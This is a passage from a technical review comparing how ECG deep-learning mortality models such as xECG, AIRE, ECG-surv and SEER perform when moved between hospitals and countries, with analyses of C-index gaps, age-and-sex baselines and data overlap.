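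xECG's overall lead in BenchECG is also of limited use for choosing a mortality model. The overall score is an average of all ten tasks, and xECG has some of its largest leads on long recordings. For example, it scored 0.932 at detecting sleep apnoea in overnight ECGs, against 0.702 for ST-MEM. On mortality with linear probing, ECG-JEPA did slightly better than xECG in Boston.

### Why a small gap is no merit

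The supervised xLSTM has by far the smallest gap, 0.020, but also the lowest C-index in both places. A hospital in Boston that chose its model by the gap would choose this one, even though its C-index there is 0.08 lower than xECG's. A model that assigned risks at random would have no gap, because it would score 0.5 everywhere.

The gap between a model's scores in Brazil and Boston mostly reflects how well it did in Brazil. The fine-tuned scores of the five pretrained models span 0.053 in Brazil but only 0.022 in Boston, so the models with the highest Brazilian scores have the largest gaps. Lunelli and colleagues print ST-MEM's gap in bold as the best in its column, although four fine-tuned models did better than ST-MEM in Brazil and three did better in Boston.

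Drops in score are easier to compare between models that started at about the same level. ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and xECG all scored between 0.817 and 0.827 in Brazil after fine-tuning, and ECGFounder's score fell the most in Boston. This is surprising because its pretraining data, the Harvard-Emory database, comes mostly from Massachusetts General Hospital, which is also in Boston. ECGFounder also differs from the other two models in its architecture and pretraining task, so this comparison can't show why its score fell more.

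### Fine-tuning compared with linear probing

Fine-tuning changed the Boston scores by between −0.003 and +0.007. ST-MEM gained 0.019 in Brazil and nothing in Boston, which suggests that what it learned from fine-tuning was specific to the Brazilian data. On the German diagnostic dataset, by contrast, fine-tuning raised ST-MEM's score from 0.867 to 0.930.

The learning rates may explain part of this. For xECG and ECG-JEPA, Lunelli and colleagues set the learning rate of the pretrained weights to a thousandth of the final layer's, and lower still for the earlier layers. Such small steps may leave a fine-tuned model very close to its linear-probed version. But the rate for ECGFounder and ST-MEM was a tenth of the final layer's, and their Boston scores hardly changed either.

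Another possible reason is the small number of deaths. Lukyanenko and colleagues counted only 8,341 patients in CODE-15% who died during follow-up, which is little information for adjusting tens of millions of weights.

The benchmark's age-estimation test is consistent with this. The models learned to estimate age on CODE-15%, where every patient's age is known, and Lunelli and colleagues tested them on patients in Boston, Germany and China. Fine-tuning reduced the average error in Boston for all five pretrained models, from 11.6 to 8.2 years in the case of ST-MEM. This test also used much higher learning rates for the pretrained weights, so the number of usable labels isn't the only difference from the mortality test.

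ST-MEM had the lowest error on age in Boston but was fourth on mortality, so good transfer on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. Lunelli and colleagues emphasise that xECG had the smallest gap on age, 1.77 years, but ST-MEM's estimates were more accurate. Their figures for this test are also inconsistent, since ST-MEM's average error across the three countries is given as 8.5 years in the text and 7.2 in the table.

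### How much of the score comes from pretraining?

xECG's architecture had a C-index of 0.710 in Boston with pretraining and 0.630 without it. The version without pretraining, the supervised xLSTM, is a weak baseline, so this gap may overstate the benefit of pretraining. On held-out Brazilian patients, the supervised xLSTM had a C-index of 0.650, while a ResNet that Lukyanenko and colleagues trained from scratch on CODE-15% reached 0.80.

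The xLSTM could also have done better with the same tracings. When Lunelli and colleagues trained it from scratch to estimate age, its average error in Boston was 9.5 years, close to xECG's 8.8. Older patients die sooner on average, so ranking patients by estimated age alone would probably have given a C-index well above 0.650 in Brazil. The training for mortality seems to have gone badly, perhaps because there were so few deaths or the settings were unsuitable.

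Weak baselines are a wider problem in this field. *Benchmarking ECG Foundational Models* (2025) reports that pretrained models often beat weak baselines, but that only the strongest match a well-chosen network trained from scratch. In *Evaluation of ECG Representations Must Be Fixed*, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing every pretrained model with a network whose weights are random and frozen, and only the final layer is trained. In their tests, such a network matched leading pretraining methods on many tasks. BenchECG doesn't include one, so it is unclear how much of the linear-probed models' score of about 0.70 in Boston is due to pretraining.

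Comparing xECG with the SimDINOv2 transformer shows the effect of architecture more clearly, because the two had the same pretraining. In Boston, the concordance index of xECG, which is recurrent, was higher by 0.009 after fine-tuning and by 0.008 with linear probing. ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA are also useful to compare, because they have nearly the same size and the same data sources. ECG-JEPA, which predicts features, scored higher than ST-MEM, which predicts voltages, by 0.012 after fine-tuning and by 0.009 with linear probing. All these differences are small compared with the drop from Brazil to Boston.

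### Risk groups after adjustment for age and sex

Lunelli and colleagues also used xECG's scores to divide the Boston data into the quarter with the highest predicted risk, the quarter with the lowest, and the half in between. In a Cox regression that included age and sex, the high-risk group died at 2.10 times the rate of the middle group (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 2.12), and the low-risk group at 0.389 times the middle group's rate (0.383 to 0.395). The high-risk group therefore died at more than five times the rate of the low-risk group.

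This is the best evidence in the experiment that xECG learned something in Brazil that holds in Boston and goes beyond estimating age. Lunelli and colleagues don't state how they entered age into the regression. If they assumed that each extra year multiplies the hazard by the same amount, and this is not quite true, the ratios could still include some of the effect of age. That remaining effect is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

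But the confidence interval around 2.10 is too narrow. In a Cox regression, the usual standard error of the logarithm of such a ratio can't be smaller than 2/√d, where d is the number of deaths. Lukyanenko and colleagues counted 25,107 deaths in the Boston dataset, so the narrowest possible interval runs from about 2.05 to 2.15. Even allowing for rounding, the published interval would require at least 170,000 deaths, and the dataset has only 161,352 patients.

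Lunelli and colleagues therefore almost certainly counted recordings and treated several ECGs from the same patient as independent. A patient who died after eight ECGs would count as eight deaths. Lukyanenko and colleagues' version of the data has 215,039 recordings linked to a death, which is enough to produce the published interval. An interval based on patients would be at least about three times as wide. It would still be far from 1, so the main finding stands, although the ratios give the sickest patients extra weight.

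### When pretraining and test data overlap

A test score can be too high if the test data were already part of pretraining. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), a paper on a model for recordings of brain activity, calls this corpus overlap. It distinguishes this from domain overlap, in which the pretraining data include a different dataset of the same kind, with similar patients and equipment. Domain overlap also gives a model an advantage, but this is an ordinary benefit of pretraining and doesn't invalidate the test.

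Corpus overlap can have a very large effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark for forecasting models that included three datasets on which some of the models had been pretrained. On those datasets, the reported advantage of these models over the best models without overlap was 47% to 184% in squared error. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model's advantage was only 0.3% to 14%. (An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the larger figures presumably use the smaller error as the base.)

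Overlap between pretraining and test data should affect ECG mortality models less than forecasting models. A forecasting model is pretrained to predict the next values of a series, so if the test series was in its pretraining data, it has already been trained on the correct answers. ST-MEM, ECG-JEPA and xECG were pretrained on Brazilian tracings but not on dates of death. Their features may still fit those tracings better than new ones, which would raise the Brazilian score and widen the gap between the Brazilian and Boston scores without changing the Boston score.

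The results show no clear sign that overlap inflated the Brazilian scores. ECGFounder is the only pretrained model that didn't see CODE data before adaptation, and it had the second-highest Brazilian score and the largest gap. If overlap had strongly inflated the Brazilian scores, the other models would probably have had larger gaps. A small effect is still possible, because only one model hadn't seen CODE data and the models differ in many other ways.

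The same research group has since used a design that seems to avoid the problem. dlaskalab's *ecg-reconstruction-risk*, a mortality model from 2026, was pretrained on about 7.2 million ECGs that the group calls "CODE-85%", and it uses CODE-15% only for reference statistics. The name suggests that the group removed the 15% sample from the pretraining data. If the remaining ECGs are 85% of the full collection, the collection has about 8.5 million, which would support the higher of BenchECG's two totals for xECG's pretraining data.

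BenchECG's rule against pretraining on evaluation datasets protects the more important score, the one from Boston. But it also excludes a large part of the field, because MIMIC-IV-ECG is one of the few large public collections and many developers pretrain on it. Berger and colleagues, for example, compare five methods all pretrained on MIMIC-IV-ECG, and none of those versions could enter BenchECG. *NeurDuo-EEG* instead keeps such models in the comparison and marks the affected results.

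Any such rule also depends on developers documenting their data. *FOUND-AF* (2026), a comparison of nine pretrained ECG models, chose its test datasets to avoid overlap with pretraining data but could not rule it out, because the origin of some pretraining data is not fully documented. Excluding a dataset doesn't exclude every patient in it. Some people have probably had ECGs at both Massachusetts General Hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess, so ECGFounder's pretraining data may include a few of the Boston test patients.

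### Reading the drop from 0.82 to 0.71

The Brazilian scores are validation scores and therefore somewhat too high, but this bias is probably small. Although each run used different validation patients, the pretrained models' Brazilian scores had a standard deviation of only 0.003 to 0.007 across runs. The gaps are much larger, from 0.058 to 0.134.

Follow-up in Boston is less certain. According to the documentation of MIMIC's *patients table*, survival studies should allow for the one-year cut-off after a patient's last discharge. Lunelli and colleagues don't explain when they ended follow-up for patients with no recorded death. If they assumed that these patients were alive for longer than the records can show, some patients who had died would count as survivors and be wrongly compared with others in the C-index. The study's relatively high five-year death rates suggest that they accounted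 for censoring in some form.

Even with perfect records, the gap would reflect more than what the models lost. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) found that scores on the same diagnostic task depend heavily on who is in the dataset. All the models in that study did best on UK Biobank, whose participants are healthy volunteers within a narrow age range, and the study concludes that scores are comparable only on the same data. By this standard, the six models' Boston scores can be compared with each other but not with their scores in Brazil. Patients in Boston may be harder to rank. BenchECG has no network trained there, which would help to show this, but the best ECG-only approach that Lukyanenko and colleagues trained on Boston data reached 0.77 on held-out patients, below the 0.80 it reached in Brazil.

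BenchECG also lacks a model that uses only age and sex for comparison. Lunelli and colleagues correctly infer that the models keep some predictive value across populations, since all the C-indices in Boston stayed above 0.6. But part of that value may come from recognising older patients by their ECGs, and hospitals already record patients' ages.

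## Does the ECG still add to age and sex at a new site?

Lukyanenko and colleagues compare networks trained at another site with a locally trained network and with a model that uses only age and sex, two comparisons that BenchECG lacks. They trained the networks and the age-and-sex models at three sites and tested them at all three. In the Boston data, a network trained in Brazil ranked patients better than age and sex did, but worse than a local network. Networks trained in Boston ranked Brazilian patients much worse than age and sex alone did.

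### Three sites and 554 models

Lukyanenko and colleagues found 14 earlier studies that trained ECG mortality models on more than 25,000 recordings. All 14 used private data, and fewer than half explicitly compared their networks with a simpler model. Lukyanenko and colleagues therefore built 554 models, mostly on CODE-15% and MIMIC-IV-ECG. Their two convolutional networks were a ResNet with about 7 million parameters and InceptionTime with about half a million. They combined each network with eight ways of predicting survival, and trained every combination with and without age and sex.

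The demographic baseline kept the same design but replaced the output of the ECG part with a constant zero, so only age and sex could affect the prediction. XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was also trained on the same two inputs.

The third site was Boston Children's Hospital, where most patients in the dataset have congenital heart disease, a heart malformation present from birth. The group had already used ECGs from the hospital's cardiology clinic to predict death within five years, in *Electrocardiogram-based deep learning to predict mortality* (2024). For the benchmark, they kept 181,976 recordings from 50,447 patients, of whom only 1,671 died. The average age at recording was 12.8 years.

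For the cross-site test they chose the ResNet with the LogisticHazard method, which came first in Boston and second in Brazil among the models that included age and sex. The table gives the median C-index over repeated training runs. Its last column uses whichever age-and-sex model did best at the training site. The preprint's title and numbers changed between versions, and these scores come from the third version, dated February 2025. Cava Lab's *Benchmarking mortality risk prediction from electrocardiograms* (2025), the group's own summary, uses the older title, but the cross-site scores it mentions match the table.

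| Tested on | Trained on | ECG only | ECG, age and sex | Age and sex only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | CODE-15% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| CODE-15% | MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| CODE-15% | Boston Children's | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | CODE-15% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | Boston Children's | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
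| Boston Children's | Boston Children's | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Boston Children's | CODE-15% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Boston Children's | MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

### What the ECG adds at home

With local training, adding the ECG to age and sex raised the C-index from 0.66 to 0.78 in MIMIC-IV-ECG, but only from 0.79 to 0.82 in CODE-15%. Lukyanenko and colleagues suggest that ECG models may add more in acute care than in outpatient care.

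The C-index probably understates the benefit of adding the ECG for a clinic in Brazil that wants to find the few patients in most danger. Lukyanenko and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all alarm thresholds. For deaths within one year in Brazil, this was 0.04 with age and sex alone and 0.07 with the ECG added, compared with 0.012 for random flagging. In MIMIC-IV-ECG, adding the ECG raised the area from 0.25 to 0.45, compared with 0.148 for random flagging.

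The ECG also helps predict early deaths more than late ones. The best Brazilian model, a ResNet trained with the Cox loss on ECGs, age and sex, had a C-index of 0.833 when only deaths in the first year counted, compared with 0.778 for age and sex alone. Over the whole follow-up, the scores were 0.828 and 0.791, so the gain from adding the ECG fell from 0.055 to 0.037.

### Why age works so well in Brazil

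In CODE-15%, the patients who died had an average age of 70.4 (with a standard deviation of 14.0), and the others had an average age of 50.0 (19.6). If ages in both groups followed a bell curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died was older than a randomly chosen patient who didn't would be

Φ((70.4 − 50.0) / √(14.0² + 19.6²)) = Φ(0.85) ≈ 0.80,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is very close to the 0.79 that age and sex actually scored. In MIMIC-IV-ECG the average ages were 72.5 and 61.1, and the same calculation gives 0.70. The observed score was lower still, at 0.66. One likely reason is that the C-index also compares patients who both died, and age is a weaker guide to which of them died first. Such pairs are much more common in the Boston data.

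The even sampling of ages in CODE-15% also helps. In the clinics themselves, where ages vary less, age would probably score below 0.79.

Differences in illness also affect how well age predicts death. Most people who have an ECG in primary care are not close to death, so their risks differ mainly by age. In a hospital, illness can put a 45-year-old at higher risk than an 80-year-old. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* examined 45,878 MIMIC-IV patients who had both an ECG and a heart ultrasound. About three quarters of their ECGs came from wards, emergency care or intensive care, and 47% of the patients had structural heart disease.

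Hospital patients also tend to die sooner after the ECG. In MIMIC-IV-ECG, about 53% of the recordings linked to a death came from the patient's last year of life, compared with 34% in CODE-15%. Repeated ECGs during a final illness raise the MIMIC-IV-ECG figure, but hospital studies that count patients rather than recordings find a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality*, half of the deaths occurred within 99 days. Deaths this soon after an ECG depend heavily on the patient's current illness, which may be visible in the ECG.

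Age also transfers between sites almost perfectly. The C-index depends only on the order of the scores, and any model in which risk rises with age puts patients in nearly the same order, wherever it was trained. Even the age-and-sex model from the children's hospital had a C-index of 0.77 in Brazil.

### Why Boston networks do badly in Brazil

The MIMIC-IV-ECG network that used the ECG, age and sex scored 0.70 in Brazil, while the baseline that used only age and sex scored 0.79. The network had the same age and sex data, so the problem was how it combined its inputs. It had learned in Boston to rely heavily on the ECG, which suits that hospital but not Brazilian primary care. The children's hospital network was even less able to use age, and adding age and sex raised its score in Brazil only from 0.53 to 0.54.

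Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. The network trained in Brazil scored 0.70 in Boston using the ECG alone. Lukyanenko and colleagues found that differences in age and sex did not fully explain why performance varied between sites, and death rates alone don't explain it either. They suspect several factors related to the care setting. MIMIC-IV-ECG has three times as many patients who died as CODE-15%, so a shortage of deaths to learn from does not explain why the network trained in Boston transferred less well.

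One plausible explanation is that a network trained in Brazil learns the signs of ageing and chronic heart disease, which also matter in a hospital, while a network trained in Boston learns the signs of acute illness. Few primary-care patients show those signs, so the Boston network may rank the healthy majority poorly.

Hospital ECGs may also be worse for learning the signs of age. *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality* applied an age-estimating network to the first ECGs of 48,950 patients with cardiovascular disease or acute illness. Estimated age correlated with actual age at 0.72, and less strongly in patients with several illnesses.

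The format of the recordings could explain another part of the asymmetry. CODE-15% tracings last between 7 and 10 seconds, and each file has zeros at both ends to bring it to a standard length. A 7-second tracing has about 650 zeros at each end, whereas Lukyanenko and colleagues added only 48 to the Boston tracings. Long flat stretches would therefore be new to a network trained in Boston, while one trained in Brazil would already have learned from both long and short recordings. The paper does not test this explanation, but it would fit the very low scores of both Boston networks on CODE-15%.

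Another mortality model trained on Boston ECGs did better in Brazil. AIRE, which a different group trained on about 1.2 million ECGs from the hospital behind MIMIC-IV-ECG, had a C-index of 0.762 on the full CODE collection. Lukyanenko and colleagues note that this is still below the 0.79 for age and sex. That comparison slightly favors age and sex, because the 0.79 comes from CODE-15%, where ages vary more than in the full collection.

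### Generalisation gap and shortfall

A model's lower score at a new site can mean that the model works less well there, that the patients are harder to rank, or both. The table makes it possible to separate these to some extent. Let C(A→B) be the C-index of a model trained at site A and tested at site B. Then

generalisation gap = C(A→A) − C(A→B)

shortfall against a local model = C(B→B) − C(A→B).

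The gap compares one model's scores at two sites, while the shortfall compares two models' scores at one site. Subtracting the shortfall from the gap leaves C(A→A) − C(B→B), the difference between the two local models' scores at their own sites. If the local models are equally well trained, this difference reflects how much harder one population is to rank than the other.

The next table applies this to the ECG-only networks. The last column compares each network with an age-and-sex model trained at the test site.

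| Trained on → tested on | Generalisation gap | Shortfall | ECG-only score minus local age-and-sex score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% → MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.10 | 0.07 | +0.04 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG → CODE-15% | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.17 |
| CODE-15% → Boston Children's | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.07 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG → Boston Children's | 0.06 | 0.06 | +0.04 |
| Boston Children's → CODE-15% | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Boston Children's → MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

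(The last entry uses 0.65 for the network and 0.66 for the baseline, so rounding alone could make it anything from 0 to −0.02.)

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. When the networks also use age and sex, the Boston network, trained on MIMIC-IV-ECG, has a gap of 0.08 in Brazil, while the Brazilian network has a gap of 0.11 on MIMIC-IV-ECG. The Boston network transfers better by this measure, but it falls 0.12 short of a local model, compared with 0.07 for the Brazilian network. Brazilian patients are easier to rank, which raises the Boston network's score there, so its gap understates how much it loses.

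A hospital choosing between an imported model and one of its own should look at the shortfall, but this depends on how good the local model is. A hospital with few recorded deaths may only be able to train a weak model, which an imported one could match or beat. At the children's hospital, the MIMIC-IV-ECG network with age and sex scored 0.75, close to the local network's 0.76.

The same calculation works roughly for xECG, which fell from 0.817 in Brazil to 0.710 in Boston, a generalisation gap of 0.107. The local ECG-only network in Boston reached 0.77, so about 0.06 of that gap is xECG's shortfall against the local network. The other 0.05 or so probably has more to do with the patients than with the transfer. A pretrained model tuned in Boston might do better than 0.77, which would make the shortfall larger. But AIRE, with its much larger training set from the same hospital, reached only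 0.775.

The ResNet that Lukyanenko and colleagues trained from scratch on CODE-15% scored 0.70 in Boston, only 0.01 below xECG. So the benefit of pretraining may be far smaller than BenchECG's comparison with a weak untrained network suggests.

The two papers can be compared only approximately, because they differ in their test patients, their treatment of follow-up and possibly their version of the C-index. BenchECG's Boston scores, for example, do not come from the held-out fifth of patients that Lukyanenko and colleagues used. Any of these differences could change a score by 0.01, but they are less likely to explain a shortfall of 0.06, especially since the ResNet trained in Brazil fell short by 0.07 within a single study.

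### Survival models and classifiers

The cross-site networks all use LogisticHazard, which predicts survival in successive time intervals. Lukyanenko and colleagues recommend such deep survival models over a yes-or-no classifier followed by a Cox regression. The deep survival group consists of three discrete-time methods, including DeepHit, and one network trained with the Cox loss. The table gives the median C-index of 40 models in each group.

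| | Deep survival models | Classifiers with Cox regression |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, ECG only | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CODE-15%, with age and sex | 0.821 | 0.813 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG, ECG only | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG, with age and sex | 0.774 | 0.769 |

The differences are small but affect how useful the ECG appears in Brazil, where the median for age and sex alone was 0.789. At least three quarters of the ECG-only classifiers scored below that. When the models included age and sex, the typical deep survival model beat age and sex alone by 0.032 and the typical classifier by 0.024. The best model in Brazil was the ResNet with the Cox loss, which does not use intervals, so the deep survival models' advantage did not come only from predicting in intervals.

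Classifiers also require a choice of horizon, such as death within one, two, five or ten years. Longer horizons tended to give a higher C-index in Brazil and a lower one in Boston, the two adult sites. For the ECG-only classifiers, the correlation between horizon length and C-index was 0.69 in Brazil and −0.80 in Boston. With age and sex included, it was 0.35 and −0.84.

A longer horizon adds deaths to learn from, but also patients wrongly labelled as survivors. In Brazil, the extra deaths probably helped more than the wrong labels hurt, because only about 2,900 patients there died within a year of their ECG, compared with 7,900 within five years. MIMIC-IV-ECG already has more than 100,000 recordings linked to a death within one year, so later deaths were less necessary for training its classifiers. Average follow-up per recording was only 2.7 years in Boston, so many of the patients labelled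 as survivors at five or ten years had left the dataset before then.

The prediction horizon had a modest effect in Brazil. For InceptionTime with age and sex, the median C-index rose from 0.807 at one year to 0.816 at ten. For the ResNet, it varied between 0.807 and 0.817 with no steady trend. The longest follow-up in CODE-15% is 7.7 years, so the ten-year classifier there was effectively predicting any recorded death.

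### Is age and sex the right baseline?

Cava Lab argues that researchers should compare ECG models with a baseline that uses only age and sex, instead of with the chance level of 0.5. A hospital nearly always knows a patient's age and sex and can use them at no cost. On this view, a C-index of 0.70 is useful in Boston, where the baseline scores 0.66, but poor in Brazil, where the baseline scores 0.79.

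A model that predicts death from normal-looking ECGs still needs to be compared with age and sex. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a review of 13 studies, emphasises that one network predicted one-year mortality even when doctors had read the ECG as normal. The review presents this as proof that networks find patterns that a standard reading misses. But one such pattern could reflect the patient's age, which the hospital already has on record.

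Studies that adjust for age provide better evidence. *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality* reports a hazard ratio of 1.45 for death within ten years in patients whose ECG age was at least eight years above their actual age, after adjustment for clinical and ECG variables. So the ECG contains information about risk beyond age.

Age and sex alone may be too easy a baseline for a hospital. Lukyanenko and colleagues trained XGBoost on the age, sex and eight automatic ECG measurements of patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG, such as the heart's rhythm interval and the width of the QRS complex. This local model reached 0.73, while the imported Brazilian network, which used the full tracing, age and sex, reached 0.71. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality* used a different baseline, a regression on clinical variables such as heart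 failure, kidney disease and diabetes, which had an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 for one-year mortality. If a hospital already has such information, an ECG model has to add to it.

The main argument for an ECG-only score is that records are sometimes missing, as when an emergency patient is unidentified or an archive of old tracings lacks dates of birth. In Brazil, the local ECG-only network scored 0.80, so it could fully replace age and sex for ranking patients. But the network from MIMIC-IV-ECG scored only 0.62 on the same patients, and even a doctor's guess at their ages might have ranked them better. The argument is therefore much stronger for a network that has already performed well on similar patients. Researchers can also use ECG-only scores to compare what different networks extract from a tracing.

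Comparing an ECG-only score with an age-and-sex score doesn't show whether the ECG adds anything, because a weak predictor can improve a strong one if it carries different information. The Boston network's 0.62 in Brazil therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from the ECG. Neither does its 0.70 with age and sex, because the network combined the three inputs in the way that suited Boston. A direct test would fit two small regressions on Brazilian patients, one using age and sex and the other adding the imported ECG score, and compare them on other Brazilian patients. BenchECG comes close to this test for transfer from Brazil to Boston. Death rates still differed about fivefold between its risk groups after adjustment for age and sex.

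## How have mortality models built in one health system performed in others?

Several groups have trained mortality models on private hospital archives and then tested them on patients from other hospitals or countries. Scores usually fell by about 0.05 or less when the new hospital was in the same country, but by more than 0.1 in some tests abroad or on healthy volunteers.

### AIRE in Brazil and Britain

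AIRE (AI-ECG risk estimation), which a group at Imperial College London published in 2024, is one of the most widely tested ECG mortality models. The group developed it on 1,163,401 ECGs from 189,539 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that is the source of MIMIC-IV-ECG. About 18% of these patients died during follow-up. The group used 50% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 40% for internal testing. AIRE predicts a survival curve for up to ten years, and the group ranked patients by their predicted survival at five years.

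| Cohort | Who was in it | Version of AIRE | C-index (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, held-out patients | Hospital patients | Original | 0.775 (0.773–0.776) |
| SaMi-Trop, Brazil | Patients with heart damage from Chagas disease | Original | 0.773 (0.733–0.813) |
| CODE, Brazil | Primary-care patients with ten-second ECGs | Original | 0.762 (0.759–0.765) |
| ELSA-Brasil | 13,739 public servants | Fine-tuned on CODE | 0.713 (0.691–0.735) |
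| UK Biobank | 42,386 volunteers | Fine-tuned on CODE | 0.638 (0.608–0.668) |

The published external concordance indices, which range from 0.638 to 0.773, come from two models. The original network performed almost as well in SaMi-Trop and CODE as it had in Boston. The two lower values come from a version that its developers had fine-tuned on CODE patients to suit primary care, so they don't show how well the unmodified Boston model would rank volunteers by risk. None of the external cohorts was from the United States.

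The CODE score also covers only part of that collection, because AIRE was trained on ten-second recordings and the group left out CODE's seven-second ones. The Boston network that Lukyanenko and colleagues tested on CODE-15%, which includes the shorter recordings, scored only 0.62. This difference is consistent with the idea that a network trained in Boston predicts less accurately on files padded with long stretches of zeros. But AIRE's patients also had longer follow-up, and the two networks differ in other ways.

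AIRE did worst in UK Biobank. Only 526 of the volunteers died, so its concordance index there is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction, but even the upper end of that range is well below its results for patients. The Imperial group points out that QRISK3, a formula for cardiovascular risk used in Britain, also does worse in UK Biobank, whose participants are healthier than the general population.

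The predicted outcome also seems to matter. For cardiovascular deaths alone, the same version scored 0.695 in UK Biobank, although the interval (0.636–0.754) overlaps with the one for all deaths. The group also used the Boston data to build AIRE-CHB, which predicts complete heart block, a failure of the electrical signals between the upper and lower chambers. Rey reports in *AI-enhanced ECG can spot patients at risk of dangerous ‘heart block’ condition* that AIRE-CHB was 84% to 94% accurate, depending on the population, in tests that included more than 50,000 people from UK Biobank. An ECG can show faulty conduction directly, whereas many deaths among healthy volunteers probably have causes, such as cancer, that affect the ECG much less.

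Adding age and sex raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.754 in ELSA-Brasil but only from 0.773 to 0.788 among the Chagas patients. As in the public datasets, the ECG alone was a better substitute for age and sex among ill people than among mostly healthy ones.

### What the AIRE group did next

Many clinics store ECGs only on paper or as PDF files, so Sau, Zeidaabadi and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches*, trained a network on images of the Boston ECGs. Its C-index was 0.780 in Boston, 0.767 in CODE and 0.747 in SaMi-Trop. This suggests that the network can rank Brazilian patients by risk of death. However, the researchers had to draw the Brazilian images from digital recordings instead of using real printouts, so the test doesn't show whether the network works on scans from a Brazilian clinic.

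The same experiment shows how much the recording format can matter. A standard printout gives only 2.5 seconds of each lead, and different leads cover different moments. When Sau and colleagues applied a network trained on full ten-second recordings to signals extracted from images of these printouts, it scored 0.737. A network trained on the 2.5-second layout scored 0.773 on the same Boston patients. The format mismatch lowered the score by 0.036, almost three times the drop in AIRE's score between Boston and Brazilian primary care.

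In Imperial College London's *AI model can predict health risks, including early death, from ECGs*, AIRE's senior author said the next step was to test whether such models improve patients' outcomes. The National's *Britain's NHS to trial superhuman AI system that predicts early death risk* (2024) reported that two London hospital trusts would start testing AIRE in mid-2025, but Rey later gave the start date as late 2025.

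The hospital study that the group has since described aims to detect structural heart disease, according to the Health Research Authority's official summary, *Prospective evaluation of AI-ECG for SHD detection*. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds* (2026) reports that the study covers 590 patients in London and Bristol and that the software looks for heart failure and valve disease. Doctors will not see the results, and the software will not affect anyone's care, according to MedPath's trial listing, *Prospective Evaluation of AI-ECG for SHD Detection*. The group's company, Cardiovolt.ai, is also concentrating on diagnosis at first, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Superhuman AI powered ECGs move a step closer to clinical use*. The study could show whether the group's diagnostic software works in British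 hospitals, but not whether AIRE correctly ranks British patients by their risk of death.

### Different ECG machines in Taiwan and the United States

*ECG-surv* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a Taiwanese mortality model at a second hospital. The team collected 4.9 million ECGs from about 1.7 million patients at the seven branches of Chang Gung Memorial Hospital. Their model, also called ECG-surv, combines a ResNet with DeepHit and predicts the risk of death in each of the next 12 months. Its C-index was 0.860 on held-out Chang Gung patients and 0.813 at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, which used a different make of ECG machine.

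Differences in equipment or patients could explain the lower score. Chang Gung recorded its ECGs on GE machines and Tri-Service on Philips machines, and the patients' average age was 60.5 at Chang Gung and 66.3 at Tri-Service. The death rate was not the reason, because 10.5% of the ECGs at each hospital came from the last year of a patient's life.

A simpler model in the same study, a Cox regression, helps to separate these explanations. It used age, sex and eight standard ECG measurements, such as heart rate, and its C-index also fell, from 0.796 to 0.764. Because it did not use the raw tracing, a change in the shape of the signal should have affected it less than the network. If its loss of 0.032 mainly reflects patients who were harder to rank, about 0.015 of ECG-surv's loss of 0.047 could be due to problems specific to the network. This division is rough because GE and Philips software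 may measure the same heartbeat slightly differently, which would also lower the Cox model's C-index.

One model ranked Tri-Service patients well. Tsai and colleagues trained it at that hospital, and Lin and colleagues report that its AUROC was 0.894 for death within one year. But its published error rates imply that only about 2.6% of its test patients died within the year, compared with 10.5% of ECGs in the ECG-surv test. The choice of patients can make two scores hard to compare, even at a single hospital.

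In the United States, Hughes, Tooley and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning-based electrocardiogram risk score for long term cardiovascular death*, tested a model called SEER (Stanford Estimator of ECG Risk) at two other medical centres. SEER estimates the risk of dying from cardiovascular causes within five years. They used each patient's first ECG and measured performance with Harrell's C-index.

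| Test site | ECG system | Patients | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (held-out patients) | Philips | 31,899 | 0.815 |
| Cedars-Sinai, Los Angeles | GE | 46,095 | 0.777 |
| Columbia, New York | GE | 458,455 | 0.808 |

SEER's score fell by 0.038 at Cedars-Sinai but only 0.007 at Columbia, although both use GE equipment, so the change of manufacturer can't fully explain the lower score at Cedars-Sinai. The change had little visible effect at Columbia, perhaps because the researchers filtered and rescaled the signals from every site in the same way.

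Some of the difference between sites may come from how deaths were labeled rather than from the ECGs. Hughes and colleagues counted a death as cardiovascular if it came within 30 days of a recorded heart attack, stroke or similar event. Those records depend on how each hospital codes its diagnoses, and the researchers had to write separate database searches for Cedars-Sinai. At Stanford, they also added deaths from a national index.

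A model's usefulness can change even when its score stays stable. Hughes and colleagues also tested SEER on outpatients without diabetes or known cardiovascular disease and compared it with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard American risk formula based on age, cholesterol, blood pressure and similar data.

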